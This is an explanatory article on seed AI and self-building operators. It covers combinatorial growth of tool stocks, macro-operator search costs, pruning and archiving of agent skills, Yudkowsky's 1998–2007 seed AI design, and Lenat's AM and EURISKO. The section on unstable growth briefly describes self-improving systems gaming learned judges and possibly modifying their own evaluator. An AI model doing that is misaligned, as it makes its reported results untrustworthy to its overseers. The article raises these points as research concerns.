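# Seed AI and self-building operators: how a growing stock of cognitive tools is pruned and archived

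## What it means for an AI to build its own operators

A seed AI is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself until it can do far more than its programmers wrote into it. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who began sketching such a design in 1998. One approach is to give a program a modest set of problem-solving tools and a way to make new tools from old ones. If some of the new tools are good at making tools, the program's ability to build grows with use. Its collection also grows, and most of what it can make this way is worthless, so the design needs a way to discard tools and a way to recover them.

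### Operators and the functions that make them

An operator is any reusable piece of machinery that a system applies to a problem or to itself, such as a heuristic (a rule of thumb), a formal rule, a function in a program or a written procedure. Research on language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls software tools, mostly uses the word "skill". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers and found at least six structurally different things called skills, from executable code to small sets of extra model weights. A system's stock is all the operators it holds at a given time, active or in storage.

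Most programming languages let one function take another as its input and return a third. Suppose `add_three` adds 3 to a number, and `twice` takes any function and returns a new one that runs it two times in a row. Then `twice(add_three)` adds 6, although nobody wrote a function to do that. `twice` can also take itself as input. `twice(twice)` makes any function run four times, so `twice(twice)(add_three)` adds 12. `add_three` is an ordinary operator because it works on numbers, whereas `twice` is a self-building operator because it takes other operators and produces new ones. Some of these new operators, like `twice(twice)`, are stronger builders than `twice` itself.

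That last step matters for what counts as recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as a loop in which the system generates a candidate change to itself, gets feedback on it, and retains or rejects it. The next round starts from whatever the system retained. The feedback comes from the evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether an operator stays. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition, under which a new version of a system is "better" only according to some evaluator.

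A loop of this kind can run for a long time while the part that proposes changes stays as its programmers wrote it. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), that part is a fixed program in almost all existing systems, so "nothing improves the loop". Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires that a gain make the system better at producing further gains. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three levels, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates. Plain self-modification changes a system's code without necessarily improving anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong form improves the capacity to improve. On this scheme, a system that only accumulates functions like `add_three` stays at the weak level however many it has, and it needs better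 versions of `twice` to get further.

### Composition and how fast it grows

A primitive is an operator that the system starts with. Composition feeds the output of one operator into the next, and the result is also an operator. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) formalizes this with a finite set *P* of primitives and a set *C* of ways to combine them. The closure *L(P, C)* is everything the system can reach by combining repeatedly. For instance, the natural numbers are the closure of zero under "add one". A finite start yields an infinite set, and the same holds for operators as long as some way of combining them can be applied to its own results.

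This is most of the appeal of self-building operators, because programmers write ten components and the system can build whatever those components can make. Momennejad and Raileanu caution that a badly chosen set of primitives also has an infinite closure, and that a system under no pressure to keep its basis small can keep growing by accumulating brittle fragments that each suit one task. They see the hard problem as finding the smallest *P* and *C* whose closure covers the tasks that matter.

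Without any such pressure, the stock grows very fast. Consider a system that starts with 10 operators and, in each round, composes every ordered pair (including each operator with itself) and keeps all the results. A stock of *n* becomes *n* + *n*², so the 10 operators become 110, then 12,210, then 149,096,310. Each round roughly squares the stock, and a fourth would take it past 20 quadrillion.

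Some of these entries are duplicates, since doing *a* and then the composite *bc* is the same as doing *ab* and then *c*. After the second round, 1,100 of the 12,210 entries repeat another entry. After the third, about a quarter do, and removing them still leaves some 111 million distinct chains of one to eight primitives. Many distinct chains will also have the same effect (turning left and then right, say, or right and then left), and how many depends on the domain. But checking for redundancy alone does not bring the stock down to a manageable size, so the system also has to select for usefulness.

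Momennejad and Raileanu suggest selecting chains of primitives by how often they recur. If the chain "calculate distance, check against a threshold, branch" appears in 90% of the solutions to navigation tasks, the system turns it into a single higher-order primitive, as a programmer turns a recurring block of code into a function. Ten primitives allow 999 other three-step chains, which enter the stock only if they also recur.

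### What a composite costs in search

A computer could store 149 million small operators without much trouble. The expense comes when the system has to choose among them.

Suppose a problem has a six-step solution and the system can try any of 10 operators at each step. Blind search, which has no hint about which operator is promising, may have to try 10⁶ sequences, or one million. If the system adds ten useful composite operators that shorten the solution to four steps, it has 20 operators and at most 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences to try, less than a sixth of the original number. If it then adds ninety more composites that don't shorten the solution further, the maximum rises to 110⁴, or about 146 million, which is far worse than having no composites at all.

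| Stock | Steps in the solution | Blind search (sequences) | Perfectly guided search (options examined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 primitives | 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 10 primitives, 10 useful composites | 4 | 160,000 | 80 |
| 31 operators | 4 | 923,521 | 124 |
| 32 operators | 4 | 1,048,576 | 128 |
| 10 primitives, 10 useful and 90 useless composites | 4 | 146,410,000 | 440 |
| 10 primitives and all 100 pairs | 3 | 1,331,000 | 330 |

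If composites cut a solution from *d* steps to *L*, a system that began with *b* operators gains as long as its total stock stays below *b* to the power *d*/*L*. With 10 original operators and a solution cut from six steps to four, the break-even stock is 10^1.5, or about 31.6, which leaves room for 21 composites. If the composites save only one step, the limit falls to 15 operators in total.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the system keeps every pair. A six-step solution is then certain to shrink to three steps, but the search still covers more sequences than it did at the start. A second round of composing every pair shortens the solution to two steps and enlarges the search to about 149 million sequences. After a third round the solution is a single operator, but the system must find it among about 149 million others. In this example, keeping every pair never makes the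 search smaller than the original.

Planning researchers call such composites macro-operators, or macros, and have known for decades that they can both help and hinder a search. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) credits Richard Korf with the 1987 result that well-chosen macros can shrink a search exponentially. Finkelstein and Markovitch (1998), in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, name the growth in options per step, the branching factor, as the main reason learned macros can fail to improve a search. A macro that is available everywhere adds one option to every step. A system can restrict it to certain situations, which adds fewer options, but then the macro rarely applies and helps less.

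How much composites help also depends on how good the system is at choosing. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) notes that macros help most in blind search, where solution length dominates, and less when there is a good heuristic, because length and branching then count about equally. The right-hand column of the table shows the extreme case of a perfect guide, which examines every option at each step and always picks the right one. Here the ten useful composites raise the number of options examined from 60 to 80. This is a problem for a self-improving system, since an operator that helped early on may become a burden as the system's judgement improves.

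An operator's utility is the work it saves each time it applies, weighted by how often it applies, minus the work of keeping and considering it. From the late 1980s on, researchers measured this for learned rules in the problem solvers PRODIGY and Soar, and found rules that added more work than they saved. The work an operator adds depends on everything else in the stock. One more useless operator adds about 34,000 sequences to the four-step search when the stock holds 20, and over 5 million when it holds 109.

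*A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) describes MACLEARN, a small program that solved peg solitaire, a puzzle in which each jump removes a peg until one remains. The program scored positions as it searched. When it went from one high-scoring position through lower-scoring ones to another high-scoring position, it saved those moves as a macro, which it could then use as a single step. It could also build macros out of other macros. On a toy board that takes exactly six jumps, it found a two-jump macro and used it twice, along with two single jumps, for a solution of four steps.

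On the full commercial board, which takes 31 jumps, MACLEARN without macros ran for more than 1,800 seconds without finding a solution. After practice on easier boards, and with unused macros filtered out, it solved the puzzle in seven steps and expanded only eight positions. When Iba let the program carry its macros from one easy board to the next without filtering them, the second board took 179 seconds, compared with 15 seconds when the program learned macros for that board from scratch. The filter then discarded 15 of the 26 macros, none of which had ever appeared in a solution. Run times roughly halved on most of the boards and fell much further on the second board. These are toy problems on 1980s hardware, but the tenfold slowdown came from a couple of dozen operators at most.

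### Four ways growth becomes unstable

Growth in the stock of operators is unstable when it makes a system slower, less capable, harder to inspect or less faithful to its tests. The four causes are the computation needed for search, interference between operators, the loss of something that other operators depend on, and corruption of the evaluator.

Interference means picking the wrong operator, and it can happen even when there is computing time to spare. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of skills and tasks that each called for one of them. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similarity between skills caused much of this drop. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly distinct skills, but adding a similar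 one for each, such as "compute the average" next to "calculate the sum", cut accuracy by 7 to 30%.

Both models were old by the time of the experiment. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, tested eight newer ones on the related question of whether an agent that sees only a skill's name and a short description will open the skill when a task calls for it. With the same agent software, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs and Kimi-K2.6 in 34%. Kimi-K2.6 reached 71% with different agent software. How large a stock of skills can safely grow therefore probably depends on both the model choosing from it and the software around the model.

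Counting operators can miss some of the growth, because an individual operator can also get longer. In the *SkillZip* (2026) experiments, agents revised their written skills over five rounds, and the skills grew to about five times their initial length on average. Each revision may have helped with the case that prompted it, but together they left repeated rules, overlapping procedures and increasingly narrow exceptions, which the model had to reread each time it used a skill.

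Deleting an operator is especially risky in a self-built stock, because newer operators depend on older ones. MACLEARN's filter credited only macros that appeared at the top level of a solution, so a macro used only inside other macros could be part of every solution and still have a count of zero. Iba therefore removed such a macro from the list of options but kept its definition in case another macro needed it. The filter never removed primitives, because some problems would have no solution without them.

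Corruption of the evaluator is harder to notice because the system's own scores still look good. Even a small error rate can admit many bad operators. Suppose a test wrongly passes one worthless operator in a thousand. It lets in about 12 among the 12,100 composites of the second round above and about 149,000 among those of the third, and all of them become material for further composites. Selection pressure makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that when a system optimises hard against a learned judge, true quality rises for a while and then falls, as the system gets better at satisfying the judge than at the task. They also describe loops in which the same model produces and grades the candidates. The grading then shares the errors of the production, and the loop most strongly rewards the mistakes about which the model is most confident.

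The kind of evaluator makes a large difference here. A formal proof checker accepts no false proof, however many candidates it checks. Software tests are dependable but incomplete, and Chen and colleagues expect any fixed benchmark to be gamed eventually. A model's own confidence is the weakest signal they consider. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) raises the further worry that a recursive self-improvement loop may be able to modify its own evaluator. This worry applies to self-building operators too, because if the evaluator is itself an operator in the stock, nothing in the idea of a self-building operator rules out modifying it.

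### Pruning, merging and archiving

Pruning, merging and archiving differ in practice in what a maintainer can undo. Pruning removes an operator from the active stock because it is redundant, harmful or not useful enough to justify the resources it uses. Merging replaces several similar operators with one that does the same work. Archiving keeps an inactive operator, or an earlier version of the whole system, so that someone can inspect it, restore it or build on it.

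Suppose a stock has three operators. `sort_up` arranges a list from low to high, `sort_down` does the reverse, and `smallest` runs `sort_up` and returns the first item. The system calls `smallest` constantly but never calls `sort_up` directly, so a filter that counts direct calls marks `sort_up` for removal. If the system deletes `sort_up` outright, the next call to `smallest` fails, and someone has to write `sort_up` again. If the system archived a copy, restoring it makes `smallest` work again. If the system had followed Iba and only removed `sort_up` from the list of operators it can choose directly, `smallest` would have kept working.

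A merge can cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the system replaces both sorting operators with a single `sort`, which sorts from high to low by default, and redirects the old calls to it. `smallest` now returns the largest item without raising an error. To undo the merge, a maintainer needs the two original operators and a record of which operators called each one.

Papers often use "delete" to mean removing a tool from active use without erasing it. In *Selm* (2026), the DELETE command takes a skill out of the active library. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines deletion as a change to the live catalogue only. It is one of the few studies to compare deletion and merging in the same agent, which recorded lessons as it worked repeatedly on machine-learning and chip-programming tasks. One version deleted any lesson that the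 agent had not picked for five rounds in a row. Another merged each new lesson with its nearest neighbour if the two were similar enough. Averaged over three models and two benchmarks, deletion improved results by 4.1% and merging by 2.2%, compared with a version that let lessons accumulate.

The gap is small, and the setting makes deletion easy. Each task began with an empty library and lasted at most 100 rounds, and written lessons do not call one another the way functions do, so there were few dependencies to break. A second comparison in the same study is more relevant to archiving. Tam and colleagues tried two ways of condensing the record of past attempts. One kept a short digest of every attempt, which the agent could expand to the full text, and improved results by 8.6% on average. The other folded older attempts into a single running summary, from which individual attempts could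 not be recovered, and improved results by 0.3%.

However, a merge can also preserve its inputs and so serve as an archive. *When Search Becomes Memory (2026)* describes an agent that designs robots and merges skills only when they express the same structural principle. The agent carries over the rules and observations of the skills it absorbs, so a reader can still trace where each rule came from.

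Archiving takes up storage but adds nothing to the branching factor, since the search skips inactive operators. A restored operator may no longer fit, however, because the operators it calls may have changed or merged since it was archived. Keeping whole versions of the system avoids this mismatch. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that store complete earlier versions in a branching tree, where an old version can become the parent of a new one, and a few agents that let a new version draw on several branches.

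## Yudkowsky's seed AI design, 1998 to 2007

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky started from an earlier point, when the machine is still far less capable than its programmers, and tried to work out how each improvement could help it make the next. He set out the design in web pages, mailing-list posts and finally a book chapter. Neither he nor the institute he co-founded ever built the system.

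### From a web page to a book chapter

The term "seed AI" was in public use by 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998) announced a draft called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in *SITE*, a message to a mailing list. The draft was 210 kilobytes long, and he thought it was about half finished. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs", and it had sections on seed AIs and on "self-enhancement and domino enhancement". The transhumanist writer Max More had prompted the draft by challenging the claim that human-level AI would lead to more capable AI.

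In November 1999 another list member dismissed talk of seed AI turning on humanity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re*, replied that he had invented the term. LessWrong, the forum he later founded, also credits him with it. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. The loop would end when the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or could create nanotechnology, meaning machinery built to atomic specifications.

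Version 2.0a followed in May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in *SITE* with the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a calmer notice, in Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he said he expected to extend the paper considerably. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" appeared in 2001, as did a companion on making such a system benevolent, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), printed in 2007, gives the fullest account of self-improvement, though most of it describes the general intelligence that a seed AI would need first.

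Yudkowsky also changed his mind about who would build the seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an open-source project and an industry around it, which would support itself by selling AI as a debugging and programming tool. A note added later marks much of this as obsolete. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, the plan was for a private research team to build the seed AI in three stages.

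### The timetable and the change of mind

*The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. Yudkowsky meant these dates more as deadlines than as forecasts, because he thought nanotechnology could wipe out humanity and wanted a seed AI to arrive first. He wrote that 2010 was not the most likely date. Later writers quote a 2001 forecast in which he put the final stage of seed AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Some versions of the quotation include the words "going critical", which are less reliably attested than the dates. No such system had appeared by 2020.

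Yudkowsky's view of the danger changed more than his dates did. In the 1999 post he wrote that he was not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's enemy. By June 2001 he had written a nearly book-length work on how to prevent that, though he still wanted to build a seed AI. In it, he argued against "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the technology at all. He wrote that humanity lacked the unity to make such an agreement, and that as computers got cheaper, AI would come within reach of countries and groups that ignored it. He also opposed regulation because he expected lawmakers to require safeguards that sounded plausible but did not work.

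In 2002 Yudkowsky was still pursuing seed AI because he believed civilization would benefit from it and might need it to survive. In September 2008 he published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about his younger self. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved from trying to build such an AI to warning against it. By 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which is close to the relinquishment he had called impossible in 2001.

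### The improver and the content base

The mechanism does not depend on the timetable. Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, the accumulated material it works on. In a system of self-building operators, the content base is the stock of operators, and the improver is whatever builds and selects new ones.

A process is weakly self-improving if the improver's intelligence stays roughly constant, though items in the content base can still help produce one another. Yudkowsky's examples are evolution, which accumulates genes, and human culture, which accumulates knowledge while brains hardly change. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent. Yampolskiy later made much the same distinction between his weak and strong levels.

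A weak process can accelerate, since knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire, and a strong process can be slow for a long time because its improver starts out so limited, so the distinction is not between slow and fast growth. Suppose a weak process grows by a steady 1% a day, which doubles its content base about every 70 days. A strong process starts at 0.25% a day, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its content base. Its first doubling takes 200 days, the second 100 and the third 50. By day 300 the weak process has grown about twentyfold and the strong one fourfold, but by day 395 the strong process is ahead, having grown eightyfold to the weak one's fiftyfold or so.

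Mathematically, the strong process becomes infinite on day 400, so any real process must depart from this curve before then. But the example shows why Yudkowsky refuses to predict a seed AI's progress from the growth of human culture. He thinks the AI's progress could be slower than exponential early on and faster than exponential later.

The AI researcher Eric Baum questioned the distinction in 2006. He suggested that the top level of a mind could stay fixed and very simple, like an auctioneer who only picks the highest bid, while better modules underneath made the whole just as powerful. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re*, answered that it hardly matters which layer does the work or receives the improvement, because an AI can use its entire intelligence to improve itself. He did think it mattered how far down the changes could reach. A person can learn new methods of thinking but cannot decide to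 run neurons at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200.

Yudkowsky stood by the passage Baum had quoted, with some corrections. He would now call the growth of culture "accelerating" instead of "exponential", and would say only that it should be possible to build some strongly self-improving minds.

### How an improvement leads to another

The feedback begins when the AI first improves one of its own components, which until then had been the work of the programmers alone. Yudkowsky calls this self-encapsulation. Suppose the AI rewrites the routine that retrieves its memories, and the programmers later make the AI better at reasoning about code. The AI can then return to the routine, find a flaw it missed the first time, and improve the routine again, so the programmers' improvement leads to a second one made by the AI.

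The second improvement need not lead to a third. While the AI has taken over only a few small components, Yudkowsky expects these secondary gains to be small compared with the programmers' own work.

How much an AI can take over depends on how much of itself it can access. Yudkowsky describes a mind as five levels, with code at the bottom, then sensory modalities (systems such as vision), concepts, thoughts, and deliberation at the top. Human deliberation cannot access most of the lower levels, so people cannot choose how their brains store a memory or form a concept. A seed AI could use deliberate reasoning inside processes that are automatic in people, for example to decide how to encode a new concept. It could also write an ordinary program and make it part of its thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could connect a search program to his intuition about the board.

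The same reasoning applies to programming skill. In this scheme, computational subsystems produce talents, and talents combined with learned expertise produce skill in a domain. An AI skilled at programming can use that skill to improve its expertise, talents, and subsystems. Expertise is the easiest to improve, talents require more intelligence, and subsystems require the most.

Yudkowsky also expected AI to have a natural advantage in programming. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time, and proposes a "codic" modality that would let an AI perceive the structure of a program directly. The idea goes back at least to a June 1999 exchange, *Re* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which describes code as a richer sensory environment than any that people have seen. Language models did turn out to be good at programming early on, but they learned it by training on human-written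 code and text, without a codic modality.

### The epochs, and why the early ones run out

An AI might be good at analysing code and still contribute little to its own development. Yudkowsky therefore tracks several kinds of progress separately and divides each into epochs. Each row of the table below shows the epochs with the same number, but an AI can be in different rows for different columns.

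| Epoch | Understanding of its own code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Can transform code but leaves the algorithm unchanged | Applies fixed routines until nothing is left for them to do | Adds nothing beyond an ordinary optimizing compiler |
| Second | Can change an algorithm to fit simple beliefs about its purpose | Searches for changes, at steeply rising cost | Improves a few components without speeding up the project much |
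| Third | Can link measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | Always has many possible improvements in view, mostly minor | Does significant work, while programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| Fourth | Can trace how source code contributes to intelligence as a whole | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

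The optimizing compiler in the first row is a program that makes other programs faster without changing what they do. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler. Running that faster compiler on the same source produces the same result again, because it still has only the optimizations it started with.

Search gets further, but the computing it needs grows exponentially while the gains grow linearly. With ten possible changes at each step, a thousandfold increase in computing lets the system look only three steps further ahead. The kinds of change the search can consider also stay limited, however much computing it gets. In the third epoch, the AI rarely runs out of improvements, but only because the programmers keep making it smarter before it does. The fourth epoch is the first in which the AI's own changes sometimes open up new parts of the design space.

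An AI in the third or fourth epoch of understanding can invent algorithms, but they may be worse than the ones its programmers wrote.

In 2002 Yudkowsky thought existing AI could not reach even the second epoch of understanding. His test was whether a system could work out for itself what two versions of a stack have in common, one stored as an array and the other as a linked list. (A stack is a collection from which the last item added comes out first.) Current language models can explain this easily, but that doesn't show which epoch they have reached in the other columns.

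The list stops before the AI matches its programmers. Yudkowsky explains that researchers treated the subject as taboo, but he describes the next stage anyway. In open-ended self-improvement, by the time the AI has made every improvement it can see, it is intelligent enough to see new ones, so progress can continue without programmers.

### The ladder question

Whether a system gets that far depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. He also compares improvements to dominoes. An improvement's own effect matters less than whether it triggers one more improvement, a handful, or the whole chain.

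Suppose each improvement leads on average to *r* further improvements of the same size. If *r* is below 1, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. Two systems whose individual improvements look almost the same could therefore improve by very different amounts overall.

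Yudkowsky offers no estimate of this kind. He writes that nobody can say at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. He is confident, however, that progress would not stop at the human level. He argues that humans are the first species intelligent enough to ask the question, and it would be a strange coincidence if a general limit on intelligence lay exactly there. He also notes that human ancestors took about five million years to gain a sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity relative to other primates, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. These are reasons to doubt a ceiling at the human level, but they do little to help estimate *r* for a weak early system.

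Yudkowsky came closer to that problem in 2006, when he responded to Baum's claim that the search for the software of intelligence is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a manageable amount of time as they grow. Yudkowsky replied that improvements to a solution of such a problem do not add up, because a change to one part breaks another, whereas evolution had found one workable improvement after another. He granted that evolution might have been searching where large gains were still easy to find, but argued that even then an AI would far surpass human intelligence before the search became hard.

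The evolutionary record supports him about brains, but a stock of machine-made operators may behave differently, as the slowdown in Iba's puzzle program suggests. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over the larger question of how quickly self-improvement would proceed.

### "Not a cheap way to achieve AI"

Yudkowsky denies several times that seed AI is a way to grow a mind from almost nothing. He calls recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". A seed AI starts to benefit from its design only when it has some intelligence to apply, and he writes that building that first working system would be "a heroic feat in itself".

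The reason is that an AI must understand itself to become more intelligent, but an AI with little intelligence understands little of any complex system, including itself. At first it can improve only small parts, and only where programmers have supplied a simple measure of success. So the programmers have to provide the evaluator as well as the first operators, and for a long time they make most of the progress. Yudkowsky also blames much of AI's earlier failure on the search for a single principle from which intelligence would follow. Composing operators without understanding them would be such a principle.

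Yudkowsky thought it possible to start without intelligence, as evolution did, although it took a very long time. *Creating Friendly AI* tells designers to assume, for safety's sake, that a system without general intelligence could begin an open-ended build-up. His advice to aim for general intelligence first is therefore a judgement about the best strategy, and he plans for the possibility that it is wrong.

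Self-building operators appear early in the plan. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, August 2001) lays out three stages. In the first, the system works toward general intelligence and modifies itself unintelligently. In the second, it uses its general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and in the third, its skills rise to human levels. Throughout the first stage, heuristics improve other heuristics in the background, as they do in Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which *The Plan to Singularity* calls the best existing example of a seed AI. As the system learns to think, thoughts gradually take over work that small pieces of code had done.

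### What the design leaves open about the stock

Several passages are relevant to how a growing system might stay in order, but none gives a procedure. The most developed concerns refactoring, or reorganizing code while preserving what it does. "Evolution never refactors its code," Yudkowsky writes. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words, more than it needs for 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution cannot reassign a spare word to a new amino acid, because almost everything built on the old meaning would break unless millions of other changes happened at once. A designer with foresight can plan such changes together, and Yudkowsky expects the "occasional refactoring" of a seed AI's subsystems.

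This addresses the problem of dependencies. If the system in the earlier example had understood that `smallest` relies on `sort_up`, it could have changed both at once. But he gives no rule for when to refactor, and no method for the AI to find everything that depends on the part it would change.

In an exercise from the 2001 milestones, the programmers delete the AI's symbol for "three" and see whether it can form the symbol again. The exercise tests learning and does not keep the stock small. The account of the third epoch mentions internal measures of how quickly a concept comes to mind and how useful it is. A system could use such measures for pruning, but Yudkowsky introduces them as a guide for inventing algorithms.

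The closest thing to a limit on growth in Yudkowsky's design is a safety feature called "controlled ascent", which he describes as a built-in check that saves the system and halts it if improvement suddenly accelerates. Because the check responds to speed, a stock that slowly filled with useless operators would never trigger it. The saved copy could serve as an archive, and *Levels of Organization* lists lossless copying among the strengths of computer hardware, but its chapter on seed AI has no scheme for keeping old versions or returning to them. The chapter also sets no maximum size for the stock and gives no method for merging similar operators or for comparing the resources an operator saves with those needed to keep it.

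One likely reason is that he pictures improvement mainly as redesign. A mind that understands its parts can replace a bad one, so it may have little need for a separate rule about discarding parts. But the AI lacks that understanding in the first stage of his plan, when the heuristics are already rewriting one another. It cannot yet judge the results, and the programmers have to do any tidying.

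## EURISKO: heuristics that wrote heuristics

EURISKO was a program whose heuristics could examine and rewrite one another, much as in the first stage of Yudkowsky's plan. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and described it in two papers, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) and *EURISKO* (1983). It is best known for designing the fleets that won two war-game tournaments. It also wrote some useful heuristics, though slowly, and Lenat did much of the pruning himself.

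### Why AM ran dry

Lenat's doctoral project was an earlier program, AM, short for Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. One heuristic was to find examples of any new concept. Another was to create a more general version of any concept with few examples. AM kept an agenda of tasks ranked by interest and worked on the top one. From sets it reached whole numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

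AM made most of these steps by changing short Lisp programs. Its test for whether two sets are equal took an item from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated until nothing was left. AM dropped the check and removed an item from each set, whether or not the items matched. The altered program returned "true" whenever both sets ran out together, which happens when they have the same number of items. That gave AM the concept of a set's size.

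After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics. He had written them for sets, and AM could not replace them with heuristics for numbers. He added some by hand, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

He later put more weight on representation, the form in which a program writes down its concepts. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, give it a "crucial and unique role", and the EURISKO paper explains the mechanism. AM altered pieces of Lisp code and checked what the new code computed, rather than working on mathematical ideas directly. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, many useful concepts have very short Lisp definitions, and a small change to one often produces another. As AM built on its own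 results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them mostly produced junk.

This is a different problem from the growth in search options. Even if a system had enough compute to consider every composite, the share worth keeping might fall as composites got longer.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, wanted a clearer account of what the program did. They used it as their example of AI research with impressive results and "somewhat obscure" techniques. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credited Lenat's work on EURISKO, the follow-up to AM, with showing that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its concepts and their meaning.

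### How EURISKO stored a heuristic

Lenat originally planned to have AM explore heuristics as it had explored sets and numbers. The results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were blocks of Lisp more than a page long. Small changes to one nearly always produced something useless or worse.

Over the next six years, Lenat split the blocks into slots, which are labelled spaces in a record he called a unit. Many heuristics ended by printing something, for example, so he moved the printing instructions into a new slot named ThenFinallyPrint. As he added slots, the average piece of code in a heuristic shrank from 60 lines to 3, and AM's old ways of changing code began to produce good results again.

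EURISKO could also add new kinds of slots. Lenat reports an average of one for every seven new heuristics, although one long run in mathematics produced seven slots and only eleven heuristics.

The finished design split a heuristic's IF and THEN into several slots. The IF slots held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant (IfPotentiallyRelevant), a slower test of whether it really was (IfTrulyRelevant), and further conditions such as having enough time. The THEN slots held different kinds of action, such as making conjectures and defining new concepts. Other slots recorded who or what had created the heuristic, when, and how useful it had been.

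EURISKO represented heuristics as units, as it did sets, warships, users and the slots themselves, so a heuristic that could generalize a mathematical operation could also generalize another heuristic. Lenat deliberately did not separate ordinary rules from rules about rules. EURISKO later separated them itself, partly because it found that rules took much longer to run on other rules. Lenat's explanation was that testing a new heuristic may require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

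### Worth scores and the agenda

Units had scores from 0 to 1,000, and many had two. Worth measured how useful the thing itself was in its field, and MyWorth measured how useful its unit had been to EURISKO. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, started at 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Its MyWorth fell to 400 after EURISKO spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

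MyWorth reflected how compact a unit was, how much computing time it had wasted and how often changes to it had proved useful. It is therefore a rough measure of an operator's utility, though Lenat gives no formula for it.

EURISKO chose what to do next by picking a topic, such as number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a heuristic to carry out the task. It rated each task by the reasons in its favour. These reasons often went stale, and new ones rarely appeared at this stage, so ratings almost never rose. EURISKO could therefore re-rate only the top task. If that task fell below the second one, the program put it back in the list and re-rated the new top task.

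EURISKO considered only the heuristics attached to the concept at hand or to a more general concept above it, and Lenat puts their number at roughly the logarithm of the total. On that estimate, going from 100 heuristics to 200 adds as many options as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A puzzle solver whose macros are all available at every step is in a much worse position. Among relevant heuristics, EURISKO generally preferred specific ones to general ones, fast ones to slow ones, and those with higher Worth. Very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, rarely produced anything useful and ended up with low scores.

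Heuristics also kept the agendas to a reasonable size. One was to split any agenda with more than four times the average number of tasks, and others were to merge an agenda that had become too short into a more general one. In one run EURISKO split the war game off from its other games and merged the two again days later, when it had run out of things to try.

### One heuristic from creation to use

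The heuristic Lenat labels R22 is the clearest example of one that wrote heuristics. For any kind of concept with two slots that can hold the same type of value, R22 wrote a new heuristic that recommended studying the cases where the two values are equal. R22 was a self-building operator, like `twice`.

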